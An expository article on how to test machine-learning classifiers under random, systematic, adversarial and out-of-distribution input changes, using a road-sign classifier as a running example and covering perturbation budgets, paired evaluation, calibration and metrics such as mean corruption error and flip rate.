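# Testing machine-learning predictions under random, systematic, adversarial and out-of-distribution input changes

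## The four kinds of input change and how each is defined

Robustness testing measures how well a trained machine-learning model's predictions hold up when its inputs change. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data gathered in the same way as its training data, but inputs in use can differ from both. A sensor may add noise, a lens may slip out of focus, somebody may tamper with a file, or a product may go on sale in a country where the developers collected no data. A model may handle one of these changes well and another badly, so a robustness result means little unless the tester specifies the change.

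Calling a model "robust" does not specify which kind of input change it can handle. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that it underspecifies both what robustness means and how to assess it. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No model can do that, because a model cannot succeed on data that bear no resemblance to its training data (*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024).

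Researchers commonly divide input changes into adversarial ones, which are meant to mislead the model, and non-adversarial ones. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), for example, groups sensor noise, image compression, weather and drift over time as non-adversarial. But these changes need different tests. Noise needs repeated random draws, a badly adjusted camera needs one run at each setting, and a new country needs new photographs with new labels. Splitting the non-adversarial group into random, systematic and out-of-distribution (OOD) changes gives four kinds in total, including adversarial changes.

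### A classifier for road signs

A model that reads photographs of road signs will serve as an example. Its developers started with a collection of photographs taken in one country, each with its correct label, such as "stop", "give way" or "speed limit 50". They used some of the photographs as training data and held back others as test data. During training, an algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels on most of the training photographs. The model's accuracy is the share of test photographs that it labels correctly.

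The model receives a photograph, x, as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The model uses these numbers to compute a class score for each possible label. The label with the highest class score is the predicted label, f(x), and the true label is y. A photograph might receive class scores of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.06 for "give way". If noise changes them to 0.55 and 0.30, the prediction is still "stop", so a test that checks only the predicted label doesn't detect the change in scores.

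A perturbation is a change made to an input before the model receives it, and the unchanged photograph is the clean input. Many perturbations are added to the clean input x, so the model receives x + δ, where δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number in x. For the road-sign model, sensor noise is a random change, and a miscalibrated camera that makes every picture too bright by the same amount causes a systematic one. An attacker who alters pixels makes an adversarial change. The OOD inputs are signs from a country absent from the training data, and these photographs are new rather than altered.

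### Random and systematic change

The distinction between random and systematic comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value. It splits this error into a systematic component, which in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and a random component, which varies unpredictably.

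Suppose a camera photographs a grey card of known brightness 120 four times and gives readings of 131, 129, 130 and 130. The average is 130, so the estimated systematic error, which metrologists call bias, is +10. The random errors are roughly +1, −1, 0 and 0. More readings would make the average more precise but would not reduce the systematic error. To remove it, a technician calibrates the camera by comparing its readings with known references and using the relation to correct later readings. According to *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), a device with an uncorrected systematic distortion skews the data in one direction, and a model trained on those data generalizes poorly to data from other devices.

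Model testers use "random" and "systematic" a little differently from metrologists. In metrology, random and systematic error are components of a single reading, and the analyst has to separate them afterwards. A tester adds the change on purpose and can add either kind alone. "Systematic" also has a narrower meaning in testing, where a systematic perturbation follows one fixed rule at one setting for every input. Metrologists would also count an error that grows predictably as the camera warms up.

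For a random perturbation, the tester draws δ by chance from a stated distribution D, without regard to the model. The result is a probability:

random score = Pr( f(x + δ) = f(x) ), with x from the test data and δ from D

In practice this is an average over photographs and draws. With 1,000 photographs and 100 draws for each, the tester makes 100,000 comparisons; if the label stays the same in 97,000 of them, the random score is 0.97 and the label-change rate is 0.03. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this quantity as "perturbation robustness", the average-case behaviour of a classifier under small changes chosen without regard to that classifier. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) applied the idea to single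 predictions and let D differ between inputs, because some measurements can be noisier than others. In both cases the score depends on D, so a score under noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness units does not apply to noise with a standard deviation of 20.

For a systematic perturbation, the tester fixes a rule g and a severity s. The rule might add s to every pixel value in the photograph, or apply a blur s pixels wide to it.

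systematic score = Pr( f(gₛ(x)) = f(x) ), with x from the test data

A systematic change involves no random draws to average over. If the model's computation is also deterministic, a second run on the same photographs gives exactly the same answer, so failures repeat. If an offset of 10 changes the prediction for a photograph from "speed limit 50" to "speed limit 60", it will do so every time, whereas sensor noise may cause an error in one frame of a video but not in the next.

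### Adversarial change and the perturbation budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses, within a stated limit, to make the model err on a particular input. Scher and Trügler stress that such changes exploit specific characteristics of the model or its training data and are not noise, although they often look like it. They can also be physical. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier attacks that fooled classifiers with carefully placed patches on real stop signs.

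The limit is essential, since an attacker with no limit could simply replace the photograph of a stop sign with one of a give-way sign. Testers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change that the test allows, and measure changes against it with a norm. Two norms dominate:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries.
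- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single entry, whatever happens to the rest.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Adding 10 to all 3,072 numbers of a small photograph gives an L∞ norm of 10 and an L2 norm of 10 × √3072, or about 554. Adding 200 to only one number gives 200 by both norms. The first change is therefore smaller by L∞ but larger by L2, so a budget needs to be stated with its norm. It also needs a scale, because many programs store pixel values between 0 and 1, where a change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 0.039.

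Whether a budget is small also depends on the size of the images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed changes with an L2 norm of up to 2,000 or an L∞ norm of up to 10 on photographs much larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs had an average L2 norm of about 50,000 and an average L∞ norm of about 250, so each budget was about 4% of the corresponding average, and the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

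With the budget in place, the definition reads:

adversarial score = Pr( f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ), with x from the test data

A photograph counts toward this score only if no permitted change δ alters its predicted label. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) expresses a similar condition as a loss that equals one if any permitted δ causes a misclassification and zero otherwise. This loss compares the prediction with the true label y instead of the clean prediction f(x).

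The same condition also has a geometric form. Scher and Trügler define an adversarial example as the input closest to x that receives a different label from x. The distance between the two is the margin of x. A photograph passes the adversarial test when its margin exceeds the budget ε, so the adversarial score is the share of photographs with a margin larger than ε.

Testers cannot check the condition by trying every change. With an L∞ budget of 10 and whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 21 values, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ altered versions of one small photograph. Testers instead use search algorithms, called attacks, to look for a damaging change. An attack can miss a damaging change that exists, so the resulting score may be too high but never too low.

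### When the worst case bounds the other scores

If the changes in all three tests stay within the same budget ε, the adversarial score cannot exceed the random score or the systematic score on the same photographs. Each score is an average over photographs, so it is enough to show this for one photograph. If no change within ε alters its label, no noise draw within ε does either, and the photograph contributes 1 to both the adversarial and random scores. If some change within ε does alter the label, the photograph contributes 0 to the adversarial score and between 0 and 1 to the random score. The same argument applies to a systematic change, provided that gₛ(x) lies within ε of x for every photograph x in the test.

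Results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrate the rule. They tested CaffeNet, an image-classification network, with changes of L2 length 2,000. Random vectors of that length changed the label of 10% of the images, for a random score of 0.90. A single pattern, optimised to change labels and added to every image, changed 85%, for a score of 0.15. Since the budget permits that pattern, CaffeNet's adversarial score at this budget can be no higher than about 0.15. The rule can also be used to identify weak attacks, because a measured adversarial score above the random score under these conditions means the attack has missed damaging changes.

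The rule does not cover Gaussian noise, the most common choice for D, because Gaussian noise has no largest value. Suppose a model takes a single number as input, the label changes at a distance of 1 from x in one direction only, ε is 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. No change within the budget alters the label, so x contributes 1 to the adversarial score. But about 16% of Gaussian draws go past the point where the label changes, so x contributes about 0.84 to the random score.

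Random noise on images usually exceeds the adversarial budget. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of an image's 3,072 pixel values has a typical L2 length of about 55σ. At σ = 5 that is 277, so almost every draw falls outside an L2 budget of, say, 128. The random test then covers changes that the adversarial test leaves out, and either test may give the higher score. If the noise is drawn from inside the budget, the worst case within that budget is at least as harmful as any draw. Systematic changes can also exceed the budget. An offset of 10 exceeds an L∞ budget of 8, and so can a slight rotation that a person would hardly notice, because it can replace red pixels with background ones along the whole edge of a sign.

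### Inputs from a different distribution

An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Write P for the joint distribution of photographs and true labels behind the training and test data, and Q for another such distribution, here the signs of a country absent from training. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses the same formal criterion, a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in testing. The measure is a difference of accuracies:

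OOD accuracy drop = accuracy on P − accuracy on Q

The OOD score is defined differently from the other three because an OOD input has no original version. A photograph of a foreign stop sign is not an altered copy of any photograph in the test data, so there is no earlier prediction to compare with, and the tester needs true labels instead. The random, systematic and adversarial scores need no true labels because they compare the model's predictions on original and changed inputs. The OOD score measures a drop in accuracy, so a larger number is worse, unlike in the other three scores. If the road-sign model labels 96% of domestic signs and 71% of foreign ones correctly, the drop is 25 percentage points.

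Which differences count as a different distribution depends on the application. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on OOD detection uses "OOD" for inputs whose labels are outside the set the model knows, while other work uses it for a change in the inputs themselves. Foreign road signs can differ in either way. A give-way sign in unfamiliar colours still has a correct label among those the model knows, but a camel warning sign has none if the developers never included that label, so the model will always get it wrong. Adding such signs to Q lowers accuracy however good the model is, so the accuracy drop is informative only for inputs whose correct label was available to the model.

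Even when the labels stay fixed, no natural boundary separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network on brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4, with no clear point at which the images stopped belonging to the original distribution. Guérin and colleagues consider one unambiguous alternative, which is to call a set of images OOD once the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user picks. Under this definition, the same images can be OOD for one model and not for another, and the term applies only to sets of images, never to a single image.

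### A target, a modifier and a tolerance

The four definitions share a structure from Freiesleben and Grote's (2023) philosophical account of robustness, on which Tamponi and colleagues build. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The relation also depends on the range of changes under consideration and on a tolerance, the largest acceptable shift in the target. The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the range shifts it by more than the tolerance. Tamponi and colleagues condense the target and modifier into the questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

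| Kind | Target | Modifier | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | share of labels kept, averaged over draws | sensor noise | the stated noise distribution D |
| Systematic | share of labels kept | camera calibration | one rule at one severity |
| Adversarial | predicted label of each photograph | pixel values | every change within ε |
| OOD | accuracy | country of the signs | one new distribution Q |

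The adversarial condition covers every change in the range, so a single failure violates it. An adversarial test is therefore suited to single predictions. A test under random noise has to target an average, because otherwise one unusual draw would disqualify nearly any model.

The tolerance depends on how the model is used. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that the acceptable loss of performance is considerably smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Without a stated tolerance, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.97 under random changes is good enough.

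### Where the kinds overlap

"Random", "systematic" and "adversarial" describe how a change is chosen, while "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes where the resulting input lies relative to the training data, so an input can carry both kinds of label. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left and blurring it until the lettering disappears are both systematic changes, but only the blurring is likely to make it unlike the training pictures. Published work freely mixes the two kinds of label. Guérin and colleagues found that researchers build OOD test sets from new classes, from altered conditions such as noise or rain, and from adversarial attacks. Ben Braiek and Khomh count snow-covered traffic signs as a shift in the data if the training photographs come from a place where it rarely snows.

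Fog can belong to any of the four kinds. Laying the same fog over every photograph is a systematic change. In ImageNet-C, their set of altered photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich combined systematic and random change by fixing the fog's severity at one of five levels and generating a new cloud for each image. Kang and colleagues made fog adversarial by taking the algorithm that usually renders such random fog and letting an attacker optimise its parameters against the model.

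Random versions of their fog and of three similar distortions barely affected classifiers, while the optimised versions produced confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones but harmed classification more. The foggy photographs are also OOD if the model's training data contained no fog, which is less certain for models trained on pictures from the web. Because each foggy photograph has a clean version, a tester can report both the share of predicted labels that stay the same and the drop in accuracy.

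A fixed pattern that fools the model on most inputs is both systematic, because every input receives the same addition, and adversarial, because the model's errors guide its construction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the one that changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the model on an image, their algorithm computed the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and trimmed the result to stay within the size limit.

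The formulas differ in the order of two steps. The ordinary adversarial test looks for the worst δ for each photograph separately, then takes the share of photographs that survive. The fixed-pattern test takes the share that survives each δ, then looks for the δ with the lowest share. Within one budget, the lowest share that any fixed pattern can reach lies between the adversarial score and the random score. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formula for adversarial robustness that puts the minimum over δ outside the probability. Read literally, it describes one pattern for all inputs, although most attacks compute a new change for each.

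Random draws become an adversarial attack when the tester keeps drawing until one changes the model's label. Suppose a single noise draw changes the label of a photograph with probability 0.01. Averaged over draws, the photograph contributes 0.99 to the random score. If the tester instead makes 100 draws and counts the photograph as failed when any of them changes the label, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 draws, the probability is above 99%. The noise is the same in both tests, but in the second the tester selects a change by its effect on the model, which is the defining feature of an adversarial perturbation.

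Searches over systematic settings work in the same way. For example, Kang and colleagues mention an attack that tries rotations and shifts of an image by brute force. Guérin and colleagues ask whether changing random pixels counts as an attack if it causes a few extra errors. By the definitions given here, it does if the tester kept those changes because they caused errors, but not if the tester averaged over every draw. A report of results from repeated noise should therefore state the number of draws per input and whether the score reflects the average or the worst draw.

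## Choosing what to measure when an input changes

Before running any of the four tests, a tester has to decide whether the prediction must stay the same or stay correct when the input changes. The random, systematic and adversarial scores defined so far measure whether the prediction stays the same, while accuracy measures whether it is correct. A model can meet either criterion and fail the other.

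### Staying the same or staying correct

A prediction can be stable and wrong, as when the road-sign model labels a give-way sign "stop" both before and after the tester adds noise. A model that labels every photograph "stop" never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect stability score. For this reason, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, compare predictions with true labels when they assess a whole model.

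A changed answer isn't always a fault either. A heavy blur can destroy the digits on a speed-limit sign, which leaves the model no evidence for its earlier answer. A change can also alter the true label: if somebody repaints a 50 sign as a 60 sign, a correct model has to change its prediction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three things that a tester can compare with the prediction on the perturbed input:

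- the model's prediction on the clean input
- the true label of the clean input
- the true label of the perturbed input

All three comparisons give the same result if the model was right on the clean input and the change did not affect the true label. If the change did alter the true label, even a perfect model fails the first two comparisons. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the third, but it requires true labels for perturbed inputs, which testers usually lack. Wang and colleagues settle for the second.

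A model's robustness can look very different depending on whether a test measures changed predictions or errors. Diochnos and colleagues analysed simple rules that read a list of random bits and answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and a model has learned a rule that checks 100. By their formulas, changing the model's answer takes about 50 flipped bits on average, but causing an error never takes more than 5. Setting the 4 bits to 1 makes the true answer "yes", while the model nearly always still answers "no". A test of prediction stability would therefore make this model look at least ten times as robust as it is.

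One way to keep the true label intact is to allow only changes that leave people able to recognize what the image shows. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they estimated how large the change could be before people's accuracy fell and before their answers became less consistent. For contrast changes to ImageNet photographs, they estimated that consistency began to fall at 0.28 on a scale of visible change from 0 to 1, and accuracy at 0.77.

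Hu and colleagues turn the two limits into separate requirements for a model. For changes within the first limit, its accuracy must not fall. For changes within the second, it must keep its predictions at least as often as it does under the mildest changes. Only the first requirement needs true labels to check. In their small illustration, the image classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled one of three original photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was one third both times, so it met the first requirement. It failed the second because it kept its prediction on only five of the six versions, compared with all three of the mildest ones.

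### Five outcomes for each pair of inputs

A tester who has true labels can record both stability and correctness. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each clean image with its perturbed version and sorts the pairs into five outcomes. It uses the clean image's true label for both, which assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label. The last column of the table below gives invented counts for a test of 1,000 images.

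| Outcome | Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | right | wrong | 60 |
| Correction (r) | wrong | right | 40 |
| Persistent error (s) | wrong | same wrong label | 50 |
| Changed error (w) | wrong | different wrong label | 10 |
| Retained correctness (k) | right | right | 840 |

The model is right on h + k of the clean images and on r + k of the perturbed ones. Retained correctness cancels in the subtraction, which gives:

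accuracy loss = (h + k) − (r + k) = h − r

label-change rate = h + r + w

Here the letters stand for shares of all images. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, but the label-change rate is 11%. The 40 corrections offset 40 of the 60 harmful flips in the accuracy loss, but add to the label-change rate. The 10 changed errors affect only the label-change rate, and the 50 persistent errors affect neither measure.

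Accuracies of 90% and 88% on 1,000 images could also come from anywhere between 20 and 120 harmful flips, with a label-change rate between 2% and 22%. Adding the actual label-change rate of 11% still leaves a range of 20 to 65 harmful flips. Reporting all five counts removes the ambiguity. Flips between right and wrong are common in practice. When Wei and colleagues tested 44 image classifiers under synthetic corruptions, an average of 13.9% of images flipped in one direction or the other.

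Matching the images also makes the estimated accuracy loss more precise, because an image that is easy or hard in one version tends to be so in the other. In the 1,000-image example, the standard error of the 2-point loss is about 1.0 point with matched images and would be about 1.4 points with two separate sets of 1,000. Wei and colleagues found that matching reduced the standard error by about 40% under synthetic corruptions.

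### Changes in confidence

An input change can lower a model's score for the predicted class without changing the prediction, as when noise lowered the "stop" score from 0.90 to 0.55. If a model's class scores add up to 1, testers often treat them as probabilities and call the highest one the model's confidence. In the "stop" example, the probability of the true class fell by 0.35. Wei and colleagues average this drop over the images that the model classified correctly both before and after the change.

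The loss of confidence matters in practice if a system accepts only predictions that meet a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would accept the "stop" prediction on the clean photograph but reject it on the noisy one. The tester can measure the share of all images for which this happens. The tester can also count wrong predictions that the system accepts because their confidence is at least 0.8.

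An input change can also raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild corruption could do this when they tested 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One of their measures is the gap between a prediction's correctness, counted as 1 or 0, and its confidence. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 has a gap of 0.8. They picked their 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, partly because corruption changed models' answers to them, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions.

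*BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific images, measures expected calibration error over the whole test set. This is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The benchmark records the absolute difference between the clean and perturbed values, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.16 counts the same as an improvement from 0.10 to 0.04. A reader needs both the clean and perturbed values to tell these cases apart.

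Confidence is less suitable for comparing models, because a score of 0.8 may correspond to 80% accuracy in one model and 60% in another. Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of their stability measure for this reason. Sui and colleagues compare each model's probabilities only with the same model's probabilities on the clean image.

### Why separate totals cannot identify the failures

Confidence measures often require the matched records themselves, as Wei and colleagues show with an example of two images. Suppose both are photographs of stop signs. On the clean photographs the model gives "stop" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. On the perturbed ones the values are 0.6 and 0.2, and in the second case "give way" gets the remaining 0.8. The threshold is 0.8. If the tester kept the two lists but lost track of which perturbed photograph came from which clean one, there are two possibilities:

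| | Pairing A | Pairing B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stop", first photograph | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| Probability of "stop", second photograph | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| Accepted and right, then right but rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Accepted and right, then accepted and wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss of true-class probability where both predictions are right | 0.3 | 0 |

Both pairings have one harmful flip and one case of retained correctness, so even the five counts are identical. In pairing A, the system merely stops accepting a correct prediction. In pairing B, an accepted correct prediction becomes an accepted error. Both pairings have one accepted error after the change, which a tester can count from the perturbed predictions alone.

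Separate counts for clean and perturbed inputs still limit how individual results can have changed. Suppose a system is tested on clean and perturbed photographs of the same 100 stop signs. It accepts 80 correct predictions on the clean photographs and rejects 30 correct predictions on the perturbed ones. At least 10 and at most 30 signs must then have gone from accepted to rejected while the prediction stayed correct. The lower limit is 80 + 30 − 100, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

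Suppose the tester also knows that the model was right both times on 84 signs. At most 10 of these can have been rejected when clean, and at most 58 accepted when perturbed, so at least 84 − 10 − 58 = 16 lost acceptance, which narrows the range to between 16 and 30. Wei and colleagues prove that, once the number of images classified correctly both times is known for each class, splitting the remaining errors into persistent and changed ones cannot narrow the range further. The same holds for the average loss of true-class probability, because both measures concern only images that the model got right both times.

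The split can narrow the possible range for how many accepted correct predictions become accepted errors, because it limits which wrong predictions can belong to images that were already wrong, and therefore which are left for images that were right. It narrowed the range in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and test condition that Wei and colleagues examined. Storing the matched predictions for every image avoids this uncertainty, and those records can also help a tester choose which images to try in a physical test.

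### Numerical predictions

Some models predict a number instead of a label. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a road sign that is 50 metres away. It predicts 48 metres from the clean photograph and 52 metres after the tester adds 10 to every pixel value. With y as the true distance and x′ as the perturbed photograph, the tester can calculate:

change in output = f(x′) − f(x) = 4 metres

change in error = |f(x′) − y| − |f(x) − y| = 2 − 2 = 0 metres

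sensitivity = |f(x′) − f(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖ = 4 / 10 = 0.4 metres per brightness unit

The change in output measures the "stay the same" criterion and can be measured without knowing the true value. The change in error measures the "stay correct" criterion. Here the error is the same size before and after, although the prediction has gone from an underestimate to an overestimate.

Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that this matters when people use a model as a measuring instrument. The model's prediction error can remain stable while the relation between its inputs and its readings changes systematically. If the distance model reads 2 metres low in ordinary light and 2 metres high in bright light, its average error is the same size in both. But a driver-assistance system that compares the two readings would calculate a 4-metre movement that never happened.

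Over many photographs, changes of +4 and −4 metres average to zero, so a tester needs both the average signed change, which shows a consistent shift, and the average absolute change, which shows how far the outputs typically move. Sensitivity also depends on the norm used to measure the input change. The example uses L∞, but for a 32-by-32 colour photograph the same offset has an L2 norm of about 554, which gives 0.007 metres per unit. The figure applies only to the offset tested, since a model's output may barely change at an offset of 9 and then change sharply at 10.

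A tester can also turn numerical predictions into passes and failures by setting a tolerance. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) does this for a method that predicts a band of values instead of a single one. It defines adversarial risk as the probability that the true value falls outside the band under at least one permitted change. A pass-or-fail score is easy to compare with a label-change rate, but a miss by 1 metre counts the same as a miss by 30 metres.

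### Choosing the denominator

The same count gives different scores depending on what the tester divides it by. In the 1,000-image example, the 60 harmful flips are 6.0% of all images but 6.7% of the 900 that the model classified correctly before the change. The 840 images it still classified correctly afterward are 84.0% of the total and 93.3% of those 900.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model is right on only 600 clean images and stays right on 588 of them after the perturbation. It retains 98.0% of its correct predictions, compared with 93.3% for the first model, but it is right on only 58.8% of all images. Dividing by all images combines errors the model already made with those the perturbation caused. The effect of the perturbation can be isolated by dividing by the initially correct images, but each model is then tested on a different set, and a weak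 model's set may contain mostly easy images.

Averages taken only over images that stay correctly classified are even more selective. Wei and colleagues included tests on photographs of printed images, some so degraded that few predictions stayed correct. The average loss of true-class probability was 43.8 percentage points across all combinations of model and condition in which at least one image stayed correct, but 21.1 points across those in which at least 20 did. No average could be computed for combinations in which no image stayed correct.

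Relative measures divide by a score instead of a number of images. *BRUCE* defines degradation as 1 minus perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A fall from 90% to 88% is a 2.2% degradation, and a fall from 30% to 28% is a 6.7% degradation, although both falls are 2 percentage points.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) calculates relative error by dividing the accuracy lost when the input changes by the accuracy gained from seeing the image. This gain is the model's clean accuracy minus its accuracy with the image removed. For the model Gemma 3 12B, the gain was 44.1 percentage points on one set of questions and 10.8 on another. Its average relative error was 6.4% on the first set and 24.2% on the second. Multiplying each gain by its relative error gives average accuracy losses of about 2.8 and 2.6 points, so almost all of the difference in relative error came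 from the difference in gain.

### Mean corruption error and flip rate

The best-known relative measure for images is mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. They divide a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, because some corruptions are harder than others. Write E(c, s) for the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) for AlexNet's. Adding over the five severities gives:

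corruption error for c = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ A(c, s)

The mCE is the average of this ratio over 15 corruptions. An mCE of 77% means that the model's errors, averaged in this way, are 77% of AlexNet's, and not that it gets 77% of images wrong. A low value can come from stability under corruption or simply from high accuracy to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure that subtracts each model's clean error rate first:

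relative corruption error for c = Σₛ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(c, s) − A(clean)]

Invented figures for a single corruption show how the two can disagree:

| Model | Clean error | Average error when corrupted | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 20% | 62% | 78% | 105% |
| Model B | 35% | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 100% | 125% | 0% |

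Model A makes fewer errors than Model B on corrupted images, but corruption reduces its accuracy much more. The model that is always wrong has a perfect relative score because it has no accuracy to lose. A reader needs the clean error to interpret either measure. In the actual results, ResNet-50 was a case like Model A. Its clean error was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7% and its relative mCE was 105.0%.

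For stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich use sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually changes, for example by tilting or sliding sideways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label differs from the one before:

flip probability = label changes between neighbouring frames / number of steps

flip rate = model's flip probability / AlexNet's flip probability

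The mean flip rate averages this ratio over the types of perturbation. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean image instead of the previous frame, which can change the result. If a label changes once, after frame 10 of 31, and never changes back, the flip probability is 1 in 30 when neighbouring frames are compared, but 21 in 30 when each later frame is compared with the first.

ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0% relative to AlexNet. In absolute terms, the smaller ResNet-18 changed its label at 15.6% of steps when the image was gradually rescaled. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Adding batch normalization, a technique that rescales values inside a network, lowered the mCE of the classifier VGG-19 from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its predictions less stable from frame to frame.

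## Testing against random noise

A random-noise test estimates how often chance errors in the input make a model fail. For the road-sign model, a tester might want to know how often sensor noise makes it misread a sign. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the noise of the real instrument and choose a distribution D that matches it.
2. Set the scale of D, such as a standard deviation of 5 brightness units.
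3. Draw many perturbations for each test input.
4. Run the model on every perturbed input and count the failures.
5. Estimate the failure rate, with an interval for the uncertainty due to sampling.
6. Repeat at other scales and plot the failure rate against the scale.

### Choosing the noise distribution

To measure a camera's noise, the tester can photograph the same signs many times in constant light and subtract the average picture from each one. The differences show how large the noise is, whether it depends on brightness and whether it is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Subtracting the average also removes any systematic error, which needs a separate test. The tester can then add randomly chosen differences to the test photographs, or fit a distribution to the differences and add samples from it. If the test photographs come from the same camera, they already contain its noise,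 so adding more doubles the noise variance.

Many published tests skip this step and use Gaussian noise or uniform noise, in which every value between two limits is equally likely. A third common type, impulse noise, imitates faulty pixels by replacing a few values with 0 or 255. The table compares all three on a mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, scaled to have the same typical L2 length.

| Noise | Rule for each of the 3,072 numbers | Typical L2 length | Largest single change |
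|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | add a draw with standard deviation 5 | 277 | about 18 |
| Uniform | add a draw between −8.7 and 8.7 | 277 | 8.7 |
| Impulse | with probability 0.15%, replace with 0 or 255 | 277 | about 128 |

The impulse noise changes only about five numbers, but changes them by a large amount. A score under one type of noise therefore may not hold under another, even at the same L2 length. Types of noise with the same nominal strength can also differ in scale, because uniform noise with limits of ±a has a standard deviation of only a/√3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PRBench* that a ResNet-18 network kept 76.2% of its correct predictions under uniform noise and 61.9% under Gaussian noise at the same nominal strength. Part of this gap may come from the difference in scale.

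Correlation between the noise in different pixels can matter more than the shape of the noise distribution. If each of the 3,072 numbers receives its own Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 5, the draws nearly cancel out, and the average brightness varies with a standard deviation of only 0.09. If all the numbers receive the same draw, that standard deviation is 5. A model that relies on overall brightness could pass the first test and fail the second. Scher and Trügler compared uncorrelated noise with randomly correlated noise of the same total variance on two small datasets. The robustness estimates changed noticeably for the dataset of iris flowers but hardly at all for the dataset of radar measurements of the ionosphere.

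Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know the true distribution of the noise. They propose searching a set of permitted distributions for the one that gives the lowest score. This score is never lower than the adversarial score for the same budget. But if the set includes distributions that always produce the same change, the search can pick the worst change for each input, and the test becomes adversarial. Testers still need records of real noise to decide which distributions to permit.

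### One input, the average and the share above a required level

Probabilistic robustness, PR, is the probability that a prediction stays correct under noise from D. Testers report it in three ways:

PR of one input = Pr( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ from D

average PR = mean of PR over the test inputs

share at level q = share of test inputs whose PR is at least q

The first measure follows *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), although that paper counts changed predictions instead of errors. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the average over a dataset. The share at level q reflects an aim that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations".

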